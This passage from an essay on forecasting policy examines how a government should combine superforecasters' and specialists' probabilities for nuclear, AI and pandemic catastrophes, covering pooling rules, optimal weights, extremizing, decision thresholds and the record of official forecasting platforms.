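A government may have good grounds for trusting a forecast and still owe citizens an explanation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some people spoke as though scientific evidence could put policies beyond dispute. Mills (2023) argues that this misrepresents both scientific knowledge and its role in practical decisions, and that it provoked a populist backlash in which sceptics cited experts' errors and disagreements as reasons for distrust.

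Deferring to a forecasting panel could make the problem worse. If a government closes a laboratory or cancels a vaccine programme because "the superforecasters say 1%", the people affected have no reasoning to examine or dispute, and the minister can't supply any. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, knowing only that a competent colleague said so. The diagnosis is correct, but the oncologist can't answer questions about it. Lackey argues that this makes it improper for an expert to assert it. Much the same objection applies to an official who announces a panel's number without knowing the reasons behind it.

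Both the XPT and the nuclear survey collected written explanations that forecasters could publish, but there is no single argument behind a median forecast. In every crisis in the Carnegie Endowment's workshops, participants named at least five different paths as the most likely route to all-out nuclear war. Two people may both say 1% for reasons that contradict each other, and a summary that hides this would give the public an argument that nobody on the panel made. Publishing a range of individual explanations is more honest, though it will also show citizens how much the forecasters disagree.

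Officials can also publish their reasons for trusting a source. Goldman points out that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a belief may still have good reasons to think that the expert's reasons are sound. A scored record is unusually well suited to public explanation, because citizens can check whether past predictions came true without understanding nuclear strategy. For forecasts of next month's interest rates or next season's flu, the record may be enough. For a new risk it is much weaker evidence, so the government has to rely more on the arguments, and specialists will often be better at explaining them.

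What specialists say doesn't automatically give the public the reasons it is owed either. In the swine flu scare of 1976, nobody published the scientific advisers' private estimates. Publishing them would have let citizens ask why the government wanted to vaccinate everyone at once. But neither the estimates nor the advisers could have settled how much risk of paralysis was worth accepting to guard against a pandemic. That choice was the president's, and he would have had to defend it whichever experts he trusted.

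## How should a policymaker combine the two groups' probabilities?

A minister who partly trusts both groups still needs a single probability to weigh against the cost of a precaution. The obvious method is to average the two probabilities, but many forecasters average the log odds instead. For the gravest risks, the two methods can give very different results.

### Two kinds of average

The minister can average the two groups' probabilities by multiplying each by its group's weight and adding the results, a method statisticians call linear pooling. With equal weights, the nuclear specialists' 5% and the superforecasters' 1% give 3%.

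Log-odds pooling first converts each probability to log odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, or log odds of −2.94, and a 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99, or log odds of −4.60. The average is −3.77, which converts back to a probability of about 2.3%.

The methods of combining the two groups' probabilities give more divergent results when those probabilities are further apart. In the eight-week collaboration on AI, the concerned group ended at 20% and the sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters, at 0.12%.

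| Weight on the lower figure | Nuclear: average of probabilities | Nuclear: average of log odds | AI: average of probabilities | AI: average of log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.4% | 2.6% | 12.0% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 2.3% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 60% | 2.6% | 1.9% | 8.1% | 1.0% |

For nuclear war, changing the pooling method has about the same effect as moving a fifth of the weight from the specialists to the superforecasters. For AI, changing the method at equal weights cuts the combined probability sixfold, while moving a tenth of the weight to the sceptics cuts the average of probabilities by only a fifth. Averaging probabilities would give 1.7% only if the minister put 92% of the weight on the sceptics. For both risks, the choice of pooling method matters more than the choice between a weight of 50% and one of 60%, so it deserves more of an official's time.

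### When each average is right

Averaging probabilities is exactly right when one group has the correct picture and nobody can tell which. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the example of a claim about "Cambridge", which could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the claim has a 30% chance of being true of one city and an 80% chance of being true of the other, and both readings are equally likely, it has a 55% chance of being true. By the same reasoning, a minister who thinks the sceptics and the concerned group are equally likely to understand AI correctly should average their probabilities, which gives 10%.

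The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* also argues that averaging log odds can give inconsistent probabilities. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging log odds gives each event about 32.5%, so the total is only about 97%. Averaging probabilities gives each event a third. A commenter replied that the results can be rescaled to add up to 100%, but then the probability of the first event depends on whether anyone asked about the other two. A minister who asks separately about each route to nuclear war would run into this problem when adding up the answers.

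The main argument for averaging log odds is that averaging probabilities discards the information in very low probabilities. If the sceptics had said 0.00012% instead of 0.12%, averaging the probabilities would still give 10%, but the estimate from averaging log odds would fall from 1.7% to about 0.055%.

Each method therefore exposes the minister to a different mistake. When the minister averages probabilities with equal weights, if one group says 20%, the result can't fall below 10%, however good the other group's evidence is. Averaging log odds lets one overconfident group pull the result down almost without limit. A group that says exactly zero forces the result to zero, which *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the "veto effect".

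A policymaker can't tell which average to use from the probabilities alone, without knowing how each person reached their estimate. Two commenters on the forum post showed this with examples that use the same numbers. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a lottery ticket look like a good buy. In the second, people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine consider only the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million, while the tenth looks it up, finds it in every variant of the COVID-19 virus and says 1 in 10.

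For ordinary probabilities, choosing the wrong averaging method usually makes little difference. Tammet and colleagues simulated bettors who staked money according to different rules. When averaging probabilities was correct, a bettor who averaged log odds would need about 500 bets to fall to half the wealth of someone who knew the true chances. If 10% is the right figure for AI and the bettor uses 1.7%, the same calculation shows the bettor falling that far behind in seven bets.

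Commenters on the forum post also reported that averaging log odds has consistently beaten averaging probabilities on resolved Metaculus questions. That is a good reason to use log odds on ordinary questions where many people have each seen part of the evidence, but a much weaker one when two groups disagree about how the world works, as the groups in the AI collaboration seem to.

### The best weight

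Where averaging log odds is suitable, a policymaker can calculate the best weights. Each group's error is its log odds minus the log odds that someone with all the available evidence would give. Suppose these errors average out to zero over many questions. Let *g* be the typical size (standard deviation) of the generalists' errors, *s* that of the specialists', and *r* the correlation between the two groups' errors. An error of 1 makes the odds too high or too low by a factor of about 2.7.

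If the generalists get weight *w* and the specialists get 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined error is

V = w²g² + (1 − w)²s² + 2w(1 − w)rgs

The best weight makes V as small as possible. Setting the slope of V to zero gives

2wg² − 2(1 − w)s² + 2(1 − 2w)rgs = 0

and solving for *w* gives

w = (s² − rgs) / (g² + s² − 2rgs)

Bates and Granger published this approach for pairs of forecasts in 1969, according to *Forecast combinations*, a review by Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022).

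Suppose the specialists' errors are 20% larger than the generalists' (g = 1, s = 1.2) and the two are moderately correlated (r = 0.5). The generalists' weight is then w = 0.84/1.24, or about 0.68, and the combined nuclear forecast is 1.7%.

| Weight on the generalists | Typical error of the combined forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 (specialists alone) | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.68 | 0.93 |
| 1 (generalists alone) | 1.00 |

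Although the generalists are better in this example, weighting the two groups equally beats relying on the generalists alone and comes within about 2% of the best possible result.

### What full deference requires

A policymaker who defers to the generalists sets *w* to 1. The formula gives *w* = 1 only when the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, which requires g² = rgs, or r = g/s. In the example, the correlation *r* would have to be 0.83.

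This condition holds when the specialists' error is the generalists' error plus unrelated noise, so the specialists' forecast adds no information to the generalists'. Generalists can forecast better without meeting this condition, so showing that they do is not enough to justify deferring to them. If the two groups' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the specialists' errors would have to be twice as large as the generalists' before the specialists' forecast added nothing.

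If the correlation is higher still, the best weight on the generalists exceeds 1 and the specialists' weight is negative. At r = 0.9, the generalists' weight is 1.29, which turns the nuclear forecasts of 1% and 5% into 0.6%, below both. Though odd, this can make sense, because when two sources make nearly the same mistakes, the worse one's forecast can show which way the better one has erred. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) found that negative weights emerge when forecasts are highly correlated. It reports that the usual practice is to set such weights to zero, which has merits but is not optimal. Under that practice, a minister would defer fully to the generalists at any correlation of g/s or more.

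People who say that ministers should defer to superforecasters may mean only that superforecasters should get most of the weight. The difference is small for nuclear war, where a weight of 0.9 gives 1.2% with log odds and full deference gives 1%. It can be much larger for AI. Full deference to the sceptics gives 0.12%, while giving the concerned group a tenth of the weight gives 0.20% if the minister averages log odds and 2.1% if the minister averages probabilities. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that the concerned group is right should therefore plan on a risk of 2.1%, about 18 times the sceptics' figure.

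Research on AI forecasters also suggests that weaker sources can improve a combined forecast. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared 70 AI forecasters on ForecastBench questions, in 16 groups. In 11 of the groups, at least one pair of weaker systems matched or beat the strongest system. Each group contained about 70 such pairs on average, so the best pair was probably partly lucky. They also learned the weights for combining forecasts from a separate set of past questions, which nobody has for a new risk.

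### Borrowed numbers and equal weights

Nobody can measure *g*, *s* or *r* for nuclear catastrophe or human extinction, because there are no outcomes to compare with the forecasts. A policymaker has to use error sizes from forecasts of elections, outbreaks or AI benchmarks and assume that skill on those questions carries over. Roger Cooke's method makes the same assumption about its test questions.

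The evidence from other forecasting questions is mixed. Specialists were more accurate on nuclear proliferation and AI benchmarks, superforecasters were more accurate on how many novices would complete laboratory tasks, and the two groups were about equally accurate across the XPT's resolved questions. If the two groups' errors are equally large, the best weight for each is 0.5, however correlated the errors are.

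Doubt about which group is better has a similar effect. Suppose a minister thinks there is a two in three chance that the generalists are better, with the error sizes used above, and a one in three chance that the sizes are reversed. The best weight on the generalists then falls from 0.68 to 0.56.

Doubt about which group is better matters more when the groups share information. Superforecasters who read the specialists' reports before answering will share some of their mistakes, which raises *r*. At *r* = 0.8, the formula gives the generalists a weight of 0.92 if they are the better group but only 0.08 if they are the worse one. High correlation therefore strengthens the case for following the better group, but only if the minister knows which group that is.

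Economists have struggled to beat equal weights even with plenty of data, as in forecasts of economic growth and unemployment, which they can check every few months. Wang and colleagues describe the "forecast combination puzzle", the repeated finding that a simple average often beats weights that should in theory be better. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) also describes the supposedly optimal weights as performing poorly in practice. Clemen and Winkler (1986) pointed out that a simple average requires no information about how precise the forecasts are or how they depend on each other.

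The puzzle arises partly because weights estimated from past data contain errors. In the example above, the minister would need more than 20 past cases before an estimated weight could be expected to beat 0.5, even if the minister knew the ideal log odds in each case. In practice the minister learns only whether each event happened, so the number needed is much larger.

The minister can at least check whether the borrowed numbers are plausible. With g = 1, s = 1.2 and r = 0.5, the typical difference between the two groups' log odds would be 1.11. The nuclear forecasts are 1.65 apart, which is unremarkable. The AI forecasts are 5.3 apart, nearly five times the typical difference, which should almost never happen. Either the errors on AI are far larger than in the example or at least one group is badly biased. This disagreement is closer to the case where one group has the right picture and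 the other does not, so I expect averaging probabilities to be the safer method for AI. The weight would then have to be the chance that a group's picture is right, which the formula for *w* cannot calculate.

### Biased errors

The formula for *w* holds only if neither group consistently overestimates or underestimates the risk. Suppose the specialists tend to give twice the true odds of a disaster, perhaps because people who fear a danger are more likely to study it. In the example, the best weight on the generalists then rises from 0.68 to 0.77. If the generalists also tend to give half the true odds, perhaps because they rely too much on an uneventful past, the best weight falls to 0.57, because the two biases partly cancel.

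Weighting the forecasts differently can't remove a bias that both groups share. If both groups give odds half as high as they should be, the odds from any weighted average of their log-odds will also tend to be half as high as they should be. Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, for example. A policymaker who knows how biased each group is should correct its forecast before combining the two, but for a new risk nobody knows the size of the bias.

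### Pushing the result away from 50%

Both kinds of average always fall between the two groups' figures, but the right answer can lie outside that range when the groups hold different evidence. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, argue that a weighted average does not behave as if it collects the forecasters' information. The usual remedy is extremizing, the push toward 0 or 1 that the Good Judgment Project's best algorithm applied. A common formula is

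t = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where *p* is the combined probability and *a* is greater than 1. It multiplies the log odds by *a*. With a = 2.5, a forecast of 60% becomes 73%.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why moving an averaged probability further from 50% can help. First, random errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. Someone whose true estimate is 99% can overshoot by only one point but can undershoot by many, so the average drifts toward 50%. Second, forecasters who know they are missing information avoid extreme answers, even though the group as a whole may have most of that information.

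On ordinary questions, the evidence for extremizing is fairly good. It improved the Good Judgment Project's Brier scores on international events. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) shows mathematically that, for one standard way of combining forecasts, extremizing slightly is more likely to help than to hurt. But Baron and colleagues found cases where the best value of *a* was below 1, presumably because the original judgments were already too extreme.

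Extremizing could improve a tournament's average score while making forecasts of rare disasters much worse. With a = 2.5, the 3% average for nuclear catastrophe becomes 0.017%, or about 1 in 6,000, far below what either group believes. If 3% was right, this error would worsen the expected Brier score by only 0.0009, which would barely affect the tournament average.

The formula also assumes that forecasters start from 50%. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) argue in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* that the starting point should be the base rate. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one, even though it is closer to 50%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two experts with independent evidence each arrive at 25%. The combined answer is 10% if both started from 50%, but 50%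 if both started from 10%.

Policymakers should extremize the average less when the forecasters share evidence. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) shows that it is best to extremize a lot when the experts' evidence is independent and not at all when it is fully correlated. Lichtendahl and colleagues found that shared information can even justify moving the average back toward the base rate. Superforecasters and specialists read many of the same reports, so their evidence is far from independent.

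For a new risk, the base rate itself is in dispute. Suppose a minister takes the 2.3% log-odds average for nuclear catastrophe and moves it half as far again from the starting point, measured in log odds:

| Starting point | Result |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35% |
| 10% | 1.0% |
| 0.5% | 4.7% |

The same adjustment lowers the estimate from the first two starting points and raises it from the third. Without an agreed base rate, the minister can't even know which direction to adjust the combined figure, and is better off leaving it alone.

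## When does the disagreement change the decision?

A minister may not need to settle which group is right, or how to average their probabilities, if both probabilities fall on the same side of the decision threshold, the probability above which a measure is worth its cost.

### The threshold and the price of not knowing

A measure is worth buying if the probability of the disaster is above a threshold, which is the measure's cost divided by the loss it would prevent if the disaster would otherwise come. Suppose a disaster would cost $5 trillion and a measure would cut its probability by a fifth. If the disaster would otherwise come, the measure saves $1 trillion on average. If the measure costs $2 billion, the threshold is 0.2%. The superforecasters' 1% for nuclear catastrophe and the specialists' 5% are both well above that, so the minister should buy the measure whichever group is right.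 If it costs $30 billion, the threshold is 3%, which is between the two estimates, and the minister can't decide without taking a view on the dispute.

The last column of the table assumes that the minister thinks each group equally likely to be right.

| Cost of the measure | Threshold | If 1% is right | If 5% is right | Most that learning the answer is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 0.2% | Buy | Buy | Nothing |
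| $20 billion | 2% | Don't buy | Buy | $5 billion |
| $30 billion | 3% | Don't buy | Buy | $10 billion |
| $40 billion | 4% | Don't buy | Buy | $5 billion |
| $60 billion | 6% | Don't buy | Don't buy | Nothing |

If the 5% and 1% estimates are equally likely to be right, the $30 billion measure saves $30 billion on average, so buying it gains nothing on balance. A minister who knew which estimate was right would buy the measure if it was 5%, coming out $20 billion ahead, and keep the money if it was 1%. That is an average gain of $10 billion, the most anyone should pay to settle the dispute. A study that picked the right group three times out of four would be worth half as much, but no study of nuclear war is likely to be that reliable.

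An extra percentage point of forecast accuracy is worth nothing if it leaves the choice unchanged, as in the top and bottom rows of the table. *Collaborative Intelligence*, an FAS proposal for US intelligence, opens with a remark Jason Matheny made as head of the research organisation RAND, that such a gain would be worth tens of billions of dollars. Matheny had in mind decisions like the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which cost trillions.

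The groups may also disagree about how well a measure works, which changes the threshold. In the nuclear survey, the specialists expected a crisis communications network to cut the risk by 25%, and the superforecasters expected it to cut the risk by 15%. If the network cost $2 billion, the threshold would be 0.16% under the specialists' estimate and 0.27% under the superforecasters', and each group's own probability would still be far above its threshold.

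### Should a philanthropist speed up science?

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, worked through a real decision of this kind at Open Philanthropy. Faster science makes people richer and healthier sooner, but it may also give small groups the ability to engineer pandemics sooner. Clancy compared the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year, which would delay that ability by a year.

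A simplified version of the model imagines a parent whose child is born just as the dangerous period begins. Let *d* be the yearly chance of dying in an engineered pandemic. One more year of danger puts two lifetimes at risk, the child's and that of the grandchild who would never be born, so it costs 2*d* lifetimes. The benefits of a year of science arrive late, so only the grandchild enjoys them. Clancy estimates that they raise the grandchild's lifetime wellbeing by 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through longer life. The costs and benefits are equal when

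2d = 0.125% + 0.261%, so d ≈ 0.19%

Clancy's fuller models give a break-even risk of about 0.12% to 0.15% a year. The superforecasters' XPT forecasts imply a yearly risk of 0.0021%, and the specialists' imply 0.0385%. The specialists' figure is 18 times higher, but both are well below the break-even, so science should go ahead whichever group is right.

The answer changes once the model includes pandemics that end civilisation, because these also destroy the future that would have followed. Clancy measures the value of that future in years of the world's present wellbeing.

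| Whose forecasts | Yearly chance of extinction in the dangerous period | A pause is better if the future is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.00016% | 19,000 to 91,000 years |
| Specialists | 0.02286% | 95 to 470 years |

Suppose the population stays constant, incomes grow by 1% a year, and each year counts for 0.2% less than the one before, a rate Clancy takes from an earlier report on the benefits of research. Under Clancy's formula, the future is then worth about 1,750 years of present wellbeing. That is above the specialists' range and below the superforecasters', so the two groups' forecasts support opposite decisions. The ranges come from two ways of modelling health gains.

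Clancy prefers the superforecasters' figures, partly because the XPT participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower risks themselves. The fifth of specialists who were best at this put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1.1%, while the worst fifth put it at 32%. But these reciprocal scores mainly measure how well someone understands both camps, and are weak evidence about which camp is right.

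Clancy also suspects that the specialists are pessimistic in general, because the XPT's most worried participants were pessimistic even about natural disasters. The third most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that an event such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the third least worried gave 0.01%. Clancy adds that specialists' work seldom corrects their pessimism, whereas forecasters lose points for being too optimistic, though hardly any for underrating rare disasters.

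The track records Clancy cites are thin, as he admits. In one project, futurists and biosecurity specialists estimated the chances that various groups would carry out biological attacks from 2013 to 2022. Their middle estimates add up to 2.75 attacks and their low estimates to 1.23. Apparently one attack happened. Even if 2.75 had been the right expectation, the chance of seeing one attack or none would have been about one in four.

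Clancy gives the superforecasters a 75% chance of being right. Even if the specialists are right, he sees a 50% chance that the dangerous knowledge is already published, so that a pause would not delay the danger, and a 50% chance that faster science would bring defences sooner. That leaves about a 6% chance (¼ × ½ × ½) that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. He concludes that funders should take extinction risk "seriously, but separately", paying for both faster science and protection against pandemics without making one wait for the other.

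Even a small chance that the specialists are right matters a great deal. A 6% chance contributes about 0.0014% a year to the estimated extinction risk, nine times the superforecasters' figure. In the model with the lower break-evens, a pause would then make sense if the future were worth at least roughly 2,000 years, rather than 19,000, leaving out any cases where faster science makes people safer. Clancy declines to carry the calculation this far because he distrusts models pushed well beyond historical experience.

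### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or a record of good judgment, and that none of these is available for AI extinction.

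Evidence can justify an estimate of the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the rate of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. There is no comparable evidence for AI. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI specialists gave at least 12% for extinction by 2100 and a quarter of the superforecasters gave almost zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

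They use a thought experiment to show why a track record can't help. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G does too, but never says less than 1%, and so overestimates some rare events enormously. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so G's forecast is wrong on only one question in a hundred, and each error barely worsens G's score. For F to have a 95% chance of the better Brier score, the two would have to answer about a trillion questions. With the logarithmic score, another common measure of accuracy, they would need about 100 million.

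This shows that average scores are the wrong test, but G's fault can be detected, contrary to the essay's claim. Pooling the events that G put at 1% would expose it, because only about ten in 2,000 would happen, instead of the 20 that G's forecasts imply. Still, passing such a test would not show that anyone can estimate the chance of AI extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that banned companies from releasing AI models openly would therefore owe those who lose out a better explanation than the median estimate from a survey. Narayanan and Kapoor worry, too, about multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. By that method, if extinction is bad enough, any probability above zero justifies any sacrifice, and even a 1% chance of losing billions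 of lives could seem to justify stopping AI development.

Aryeh Englander replied on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that carried the essay, that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. A government that turns down the $30 billion measure is also acting as if the probability were below 3%, even if it refuses to give a number. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to giving a figure themselves. When the head of the Federal Trade Commission called her own 15% estimate optimistic, they replied that it was about a thousand times what they would call optimistic, which implies something like 0.015%.

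Some argue that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their estimates, while their opponents need not. That principle is defensible for a ban, but it helps much less in deciding whether to spend $2 billion on monitoring, which restricts hardly anyone.

### Measures that suit both views, and precaution

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They prefer these to restrictions. Defences against cybercrime would qualify. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's experts expect Americans to report cybercrime losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. A programme that cut those losses by a tenth for $2 billion a year would pay for itself in either case.

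Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, described a related standard at a panel reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026). She would judge disaster managers by the harm they avoid once a disaster comes, so 4,000 deaths where there could have been 100,000 would count as success. Hospitals and emergency stockpiles reduce harm whatever causes the disaster, so their value depends less on any one disputed probability, though they offer little protection against extinction.

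Choosing measures that both groups would approve can rule out the best response to a serious danger. Suppose the minister can buy either the $30 billion measure or a $2 billion one that cuts the same risk by a twentieth.

| Measure | Net gain if 1% is right | Net gain if 5% is right |
|---|---|---|
| Large ($30 billion, cuts risk by a fifth) | −$20 billion | +$20 billion |
| Small ($2 billion, cuts risk by a twentieth) | +$0.5 billion | +$10.5 billion |

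The small measure is worth its cost under both views, and it is clearly the better choice if they are equally likely to be right. But if the specialists are right, choosing it over the large measure gives up $9.5 billion of protection. A minister who thinks the specialists are more than about 68% likely to be right should buy the large measure, so the compromise makes the weighting of the two views less important but not irrelevant.

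A precautionary minister would plan on the higher estimate whenever the loss would be catastrophic. This guards against complacency, but it lets the most alarmed adviser decide, and a government that applied the rule to every danger would run out of money. It is also not always clear which option is cautious. Pausing science, for example, could delay defences against an engineered pandemic. Clancy points out that COVID-19 drew even more clinical trials than its death toll would have predicted, and that both XPT groups expected the yearly risk of engineered pandemics to decline after 2050. If that decline depends on science, a pause would lengthen the dangerous period.

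Governments can also prepare a burdensome measure now and apply it only if AI reaches a stated milestone. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, so a measure that is justified only when the risk exceeds 5% would be justified only if progress is rapid. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones because these can be scored. But a milestone may pass before officials notice, as happened when an AI model matched top virologists on a laboratory test years earlier than most forecasters had expected.

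### Which questions to ask which group

A probability is useful to a minister only if it answers a question the minister has. In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, Michael Story, who worked on the Good Judgment Project, gives the example of North Korea. A tournament needs a question like whether the country will launch a missile that flies more than 900 miles by a set date, but leaders want to know how worried they should be and what they should do. Story adds that a tournament can't warn anyone about a danger nobody thought to ask about.

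Calibrated generalists are best suited to forecasting whether a measurable event will happen by a set date. In an outbreak, a health minister could ask them whether hospital admissions will pass a given number by 1 March, and check the answer a few weeks later. Specialists should still answer questions about mechanisms and options. That fits Dominic Cummings's reported preference for explanations, because in early 2020 the British government had to work out its options before anyone could forecast their results.

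Story writes that his superforecaster friends understood masks, airborne transmission and the arrival of vaccines well before official advice caught up, but that they shared most of these insights in social media posts and private briefings rather than on forecasting platforms. A good forecasting record may therefore also be a sensible way to choose whose explanations to read. Story has a stake in this account, since his organisation, the Swift Centre, produces such briefings.

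As the COVID-19 forecasts showed, neither group has earned much trust in predicting the effects of policies. For some dangers, it is also unclear what would happen without the policy. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that companies try to make their AI systems controllable simply because customers want products that work. A forecast of AI catastrophe therefore already includes guesses about how much safety work people will do, so an official can't tell from it what a new law would add. For these questions, ministers should ask both groups for probabilities with and without the policy, and run a trial where possible.

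### What governments have done with scored forecasts

The United States and Britain have both built forecasting platforms for their officials, but neither country has shown that the forecasts changed many decisions. To learn why US intelligence made so little use of its prediction market, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the platforms. Of these, 60% blamed bureaucratic politics, such as the lack of any career reward for using the forecasts, 56% blamed decision-makers' lack of interest, and 48% said that people did not know how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% mentioned distrust of an opaque method. No office wanted to run the market either. The National Intelligence Council took it on, then handed it back to IARPA, which decided that operating a finished system was outside its remit.

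One interviewee said that most high-stakes foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That is true whenever the threshold, meaning the probability at which the decision would change, lies outside that range. It is also a fair complaint about platforms that publish probabilities without asking which decisions they could affect. But it doesn't justify ignoring forecasts in general, because an official has to estimate both the probability and the threshold to know which is higher.

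In 2022, Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reported that the National Intelligence Council would try crowd forecasting again. An unclassified programme outside the intelligence agencies lasted longer. It began at Georgetown University as Foretell, whose competitions the Samotsvety group won, moved to the University of Maryland as INFER, and became the RAND Forecasting Initiative in 2024. In May 2025, RAND still hoped to make it the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). The programme has since closed, and its website is a read-only archive of 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people. RAND states there that the forecasts informed its research and policy analysis, but does not name a decision they changed.

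Britain's version, Cosmic Bazaar, opened in April 2020. Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies used it to forecast matters such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). In its first year, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and elsewhere made more than 10,000 forecasts. Perry World House cited it as proof that a government could make crowd forecasting work, and in 2023 INFER agreed to compare its forecasts with Cosmic Bazaar's on identical questions about science and technology (INFER, 2023). Britain has reportedly since closed its internal forecasting market. The high participation shows that officials were willing to forecast, but not that ministers acted on the results.

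The clearest examples of use come from a smaller project. Czech Priorities, a think tank in Prague, ran a tournament from October 2022 to March 2023 with 54 questions, nearly all of them written with 16 public institutions. A handful of the institutions acted on the reports. Some used them in redesigning debt relief in Czechia, where about 6% of people have debts in arrears, and Slovakia's finance ministry used forecasts of unlikely economic outcomes to check its own. Other partners said they had used the forecasts, but the organisers had seen no evidence of it. The organisers also found that only about a quarter of promising contacts stayed to the end, and they advise others not to expect large, measurable effects.

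These are the organisers' own accounts, and an institution that acted on a forecast might have done the same without it. Story wrote in January 2022, in a thread reproduced by the newsletter Telling the Future, that after more than 1,000 answered questions it was "surprisingly hard to find an example" of a forecast that had changed a course of action and benefited its user. Ezra Karger told the panel at Harvard Kennedy School that researchers should start from the questions policymakers care about. A programme could easily check whether its forecasts matter by asking officials to write down their threshold and intended choice before they see the probability.
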